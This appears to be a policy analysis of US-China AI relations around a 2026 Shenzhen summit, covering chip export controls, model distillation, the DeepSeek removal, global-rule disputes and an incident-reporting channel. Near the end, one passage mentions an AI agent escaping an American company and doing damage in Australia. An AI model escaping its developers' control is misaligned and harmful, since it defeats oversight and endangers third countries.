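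The presidents expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and AsiaOne reports that decisions on the truce and the final tariff cuts would probably wait until the Miami meeting. Rubio expected AI to come up at the summit too, but neither government has announced a specific decision on AI for it. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by Reuters, expects stability but no great progress.

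### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. It extends to chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies could use to get round the earlier limits. A developer that could not import a chip could rent time on the same type of chip abroad, send its data there and bring home the finished model.

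US chip controls slow Chinese AI development without requiring American companies to slow down. For Washington, they provide part of the benefit of an agreement on pace, which weakens its reason to bargain. The controls also add to Beijing's suspicion of American safety proposals.

The United States could in principle offer chips in exchange for Chinese restraint, but it has little to offer now. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few while China builds up its own industry. Better chips would be more attractive, but unless inspectors could see how their owners used them, they would also speed up the development that a pacing agreement is meant to slow.

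The timing had a domestic cause. Reuters links the administration's effort to close loopholes with an alleged Chinese spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned on 12 November. Beijing denies the allegation (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Bessent had also aired differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chips, though he played them down after Shenzhen. Chinese officials who saw the rule as a calculated insult before the summit may have overestimated how much Washington had planned it.

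### Copying and the removal of DeepSeek

The second technology dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This lets the developer avoid much of the expensive work of discovering how to produce them. In September, American agencies accused several Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way.

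The method can be very cheap. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $50,000, far less than training a frontier model. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and its developer still needs chips and skilled engineers. But if companies can close even part of the gap this cheaply, a lead is harder to keep than the racing argument implies.

The dispute over copying damages trust, because American officials ask why a government that tolerates copying would enforce a limit on training. But Chinese reliance on copying could also make a pause less dangerous for the United States. If Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models, they would slow down soon after American companies did, once they had caught up with the last published model. If they can advance alone, the United States would lose its lead during a pause. Nobody outside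 the companies can say with confidence how much of their progress comes from copying.

The natural American response is to restrict who can use the best models, which adds to the Chinese complaint about unequal access. The companies could limit suspicious customers' access without a government agreement. A shared rule against large-scale extraction would be more ambitious, and Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access for ordinary Chinese customers.

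Washington's order in autumn 2026 to remove DeepSeek products from civilian agencies is a smaller obstacle. It does not slow the development of Chinese models, and agencies can switch to an American product the same day. Many governments would hesitate to let a rival's software handle official documents. But Reuters reports that the administration is also considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. This would extend the dispute from government security to the commercial market, where Microsoft and others profit from Chinese models, and Beijing could more plausibly call it protectionism.

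### Trump's objection to global rules

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi differed most on international regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

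The Trump administration does not object to talking with China. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. This position leaves room for a bilateral channel or a shared warning procedure, but very little for an international inspectorate, which any serious limit on frontier development would probably need.

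Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but it would constrain China only if it led to specific obligations. Almost every government can endorse keeping AI under human control, and neither government's account of Shenzhen contains an offer to admit inspectors or limit training. Xi asked for safer AI and closer coordination but not for slower development, and the day before he had boasted to business leaders that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" in China.

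### Obstacles that would remain between allies

One way to separate the effects of rivalry from other causes is to ask which disputes the United States would still have if China were an ally.

| Obstacle | Would it remain between allies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip controls** | Mostly not | American firms may sell their best chips in Britain |
| **Copying of models** | Partly | A company objects to any competitor that copies it |
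| **Removal of DeepSeek** | Mostly not | The main fear is the Chinese government's influence over the supplier |
| **Opposition to global rules** | Yes | Trump also rejects strict regulation at home |
| **Slow delivery of Chinese promises** | Mostly not | Beijing keeps concessions back as leverage |

Shen told Reuters that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. China is on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Its rare earth shipments remain far below earlier levels. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks Xi's goal was simply to keep talking.

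Delivering promised benefits in steps can also help rivals cooperate. If each country hands over its part of a deal in ten equal portions and stops when the other does, a country that cheats can gain only about a tenth of the benefit before the other reacts. The US and Chinese governments could exchange testing methods this way. The approach would not work for a ban on large training runs, because a country that secretly completed one would have the whole model at once.

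The American side also faces domestic political pressure. Republicans lost the midterm elections, and members of both parties in Congress want a tougher line on China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a House committee report called for limits on investment in China's aerospace industry, and a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also lists the changed politics in Washington among the threats to the truce. Farm exports offer Trump a quicker reward. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides may want to show results and build trust by starting with something easy, and he considers agriculture easier than AI and chips.

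Companies' interests conflict. Nvidia would profit from looser chip controls, which Beijing also wants. Anthropic wants the controls to stay and supports an American slowdown. Cloud companies earn money from Chinese models, while American developers lose customers to those models. The White House can find a company to support almost any policy it prefers, so lobbying alone cannot explain why it chose a dialogue over a limit on the pace of AI.

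### Other states and competing institutions

Other countries have reason to worry about rules that the United States and China write alone, and the two rivals are competing to organise those countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Beijing also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated on 28 September. Either body might give developing countries more of a voice, but China would have particular influence over an organisation it founded and hosted.

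The United States has pursued an alternative with a smaller group, signing a text on AI with nine other countries in mid-November. China News Service reported that journalists asked Mao Ning about a supply-chain agreement, while Yicai reported that they asked about a declaration on AI. Neither report names the text, so it is unclear whether it is the Carolina Principles, which Washington backs. Mao replied that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

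If the text does cover supply chains, it could unintentionally help to verify an agreement to limit AI training. Such an agreement would need the countries that make chips and chip-making machines to report where their products go, and a group that already shared this information could help to check compliance. But if the group exists to keep chips from China, Beijing will not accept it as a neutral inspector.

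Britain is trying to bring the United States and China into one arrangement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham intends to seek it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both powers, an advantage over the ten-country group. But it works by consensus, and the United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, has asked it not to govern AI.

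The United States and China have come closer to accepting incident disclosure than any other part of the compact, since they agreed on their own channel for it in September. Independent checks would be much harder to agree on. Britain could make progress by asking the two countries to copy other governments into serious warnings. An AI agent that escapes from an American company may well do its damage in a third country, as the OpenAI agent did in Australia, and a warning sent only between Washington and Beijing would not reach that country.

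### The record on pace, workers and dangerous uses

None of the public results limits the pace of development. The American employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July wanted their government to support international work on tools for slowing AI, but neither the September texts nor the accounts of Shenzhen mention such work. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that view, a faster American pace is a safety measure that a mutual pause would remove.

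The talks produced nothing on the pace of deployment or on displaced workers. China's list of eight results from September includes items as minor as two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but nothing on employment. Rivalry is a poor explanation for this gap, since exchanges on retraining carry so little risk; neither government seems to have asked for them.

Almost everything the two governments agreed on concerns dangerous uses of AI. Even here, agreement has taken a weaker form since 2024, when both governments published the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. The 2026 military understanding covers more decisions but is known only from one government's account. The incident channel is better documented, because both governments announced it in nearly the same words.

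The two governments could finish setting up the channel without settling their larger disputes. They would need to name the officials on duty, agree on a few examples of reportable incidents, set a time limit for replies and run a test call. None of these steps would reveal a model's weights or lose either country a customer. If the governments have not done this some months after Miami, neglect or bureaucratic disagreement will be a more likely explanation than fear of falling behind.
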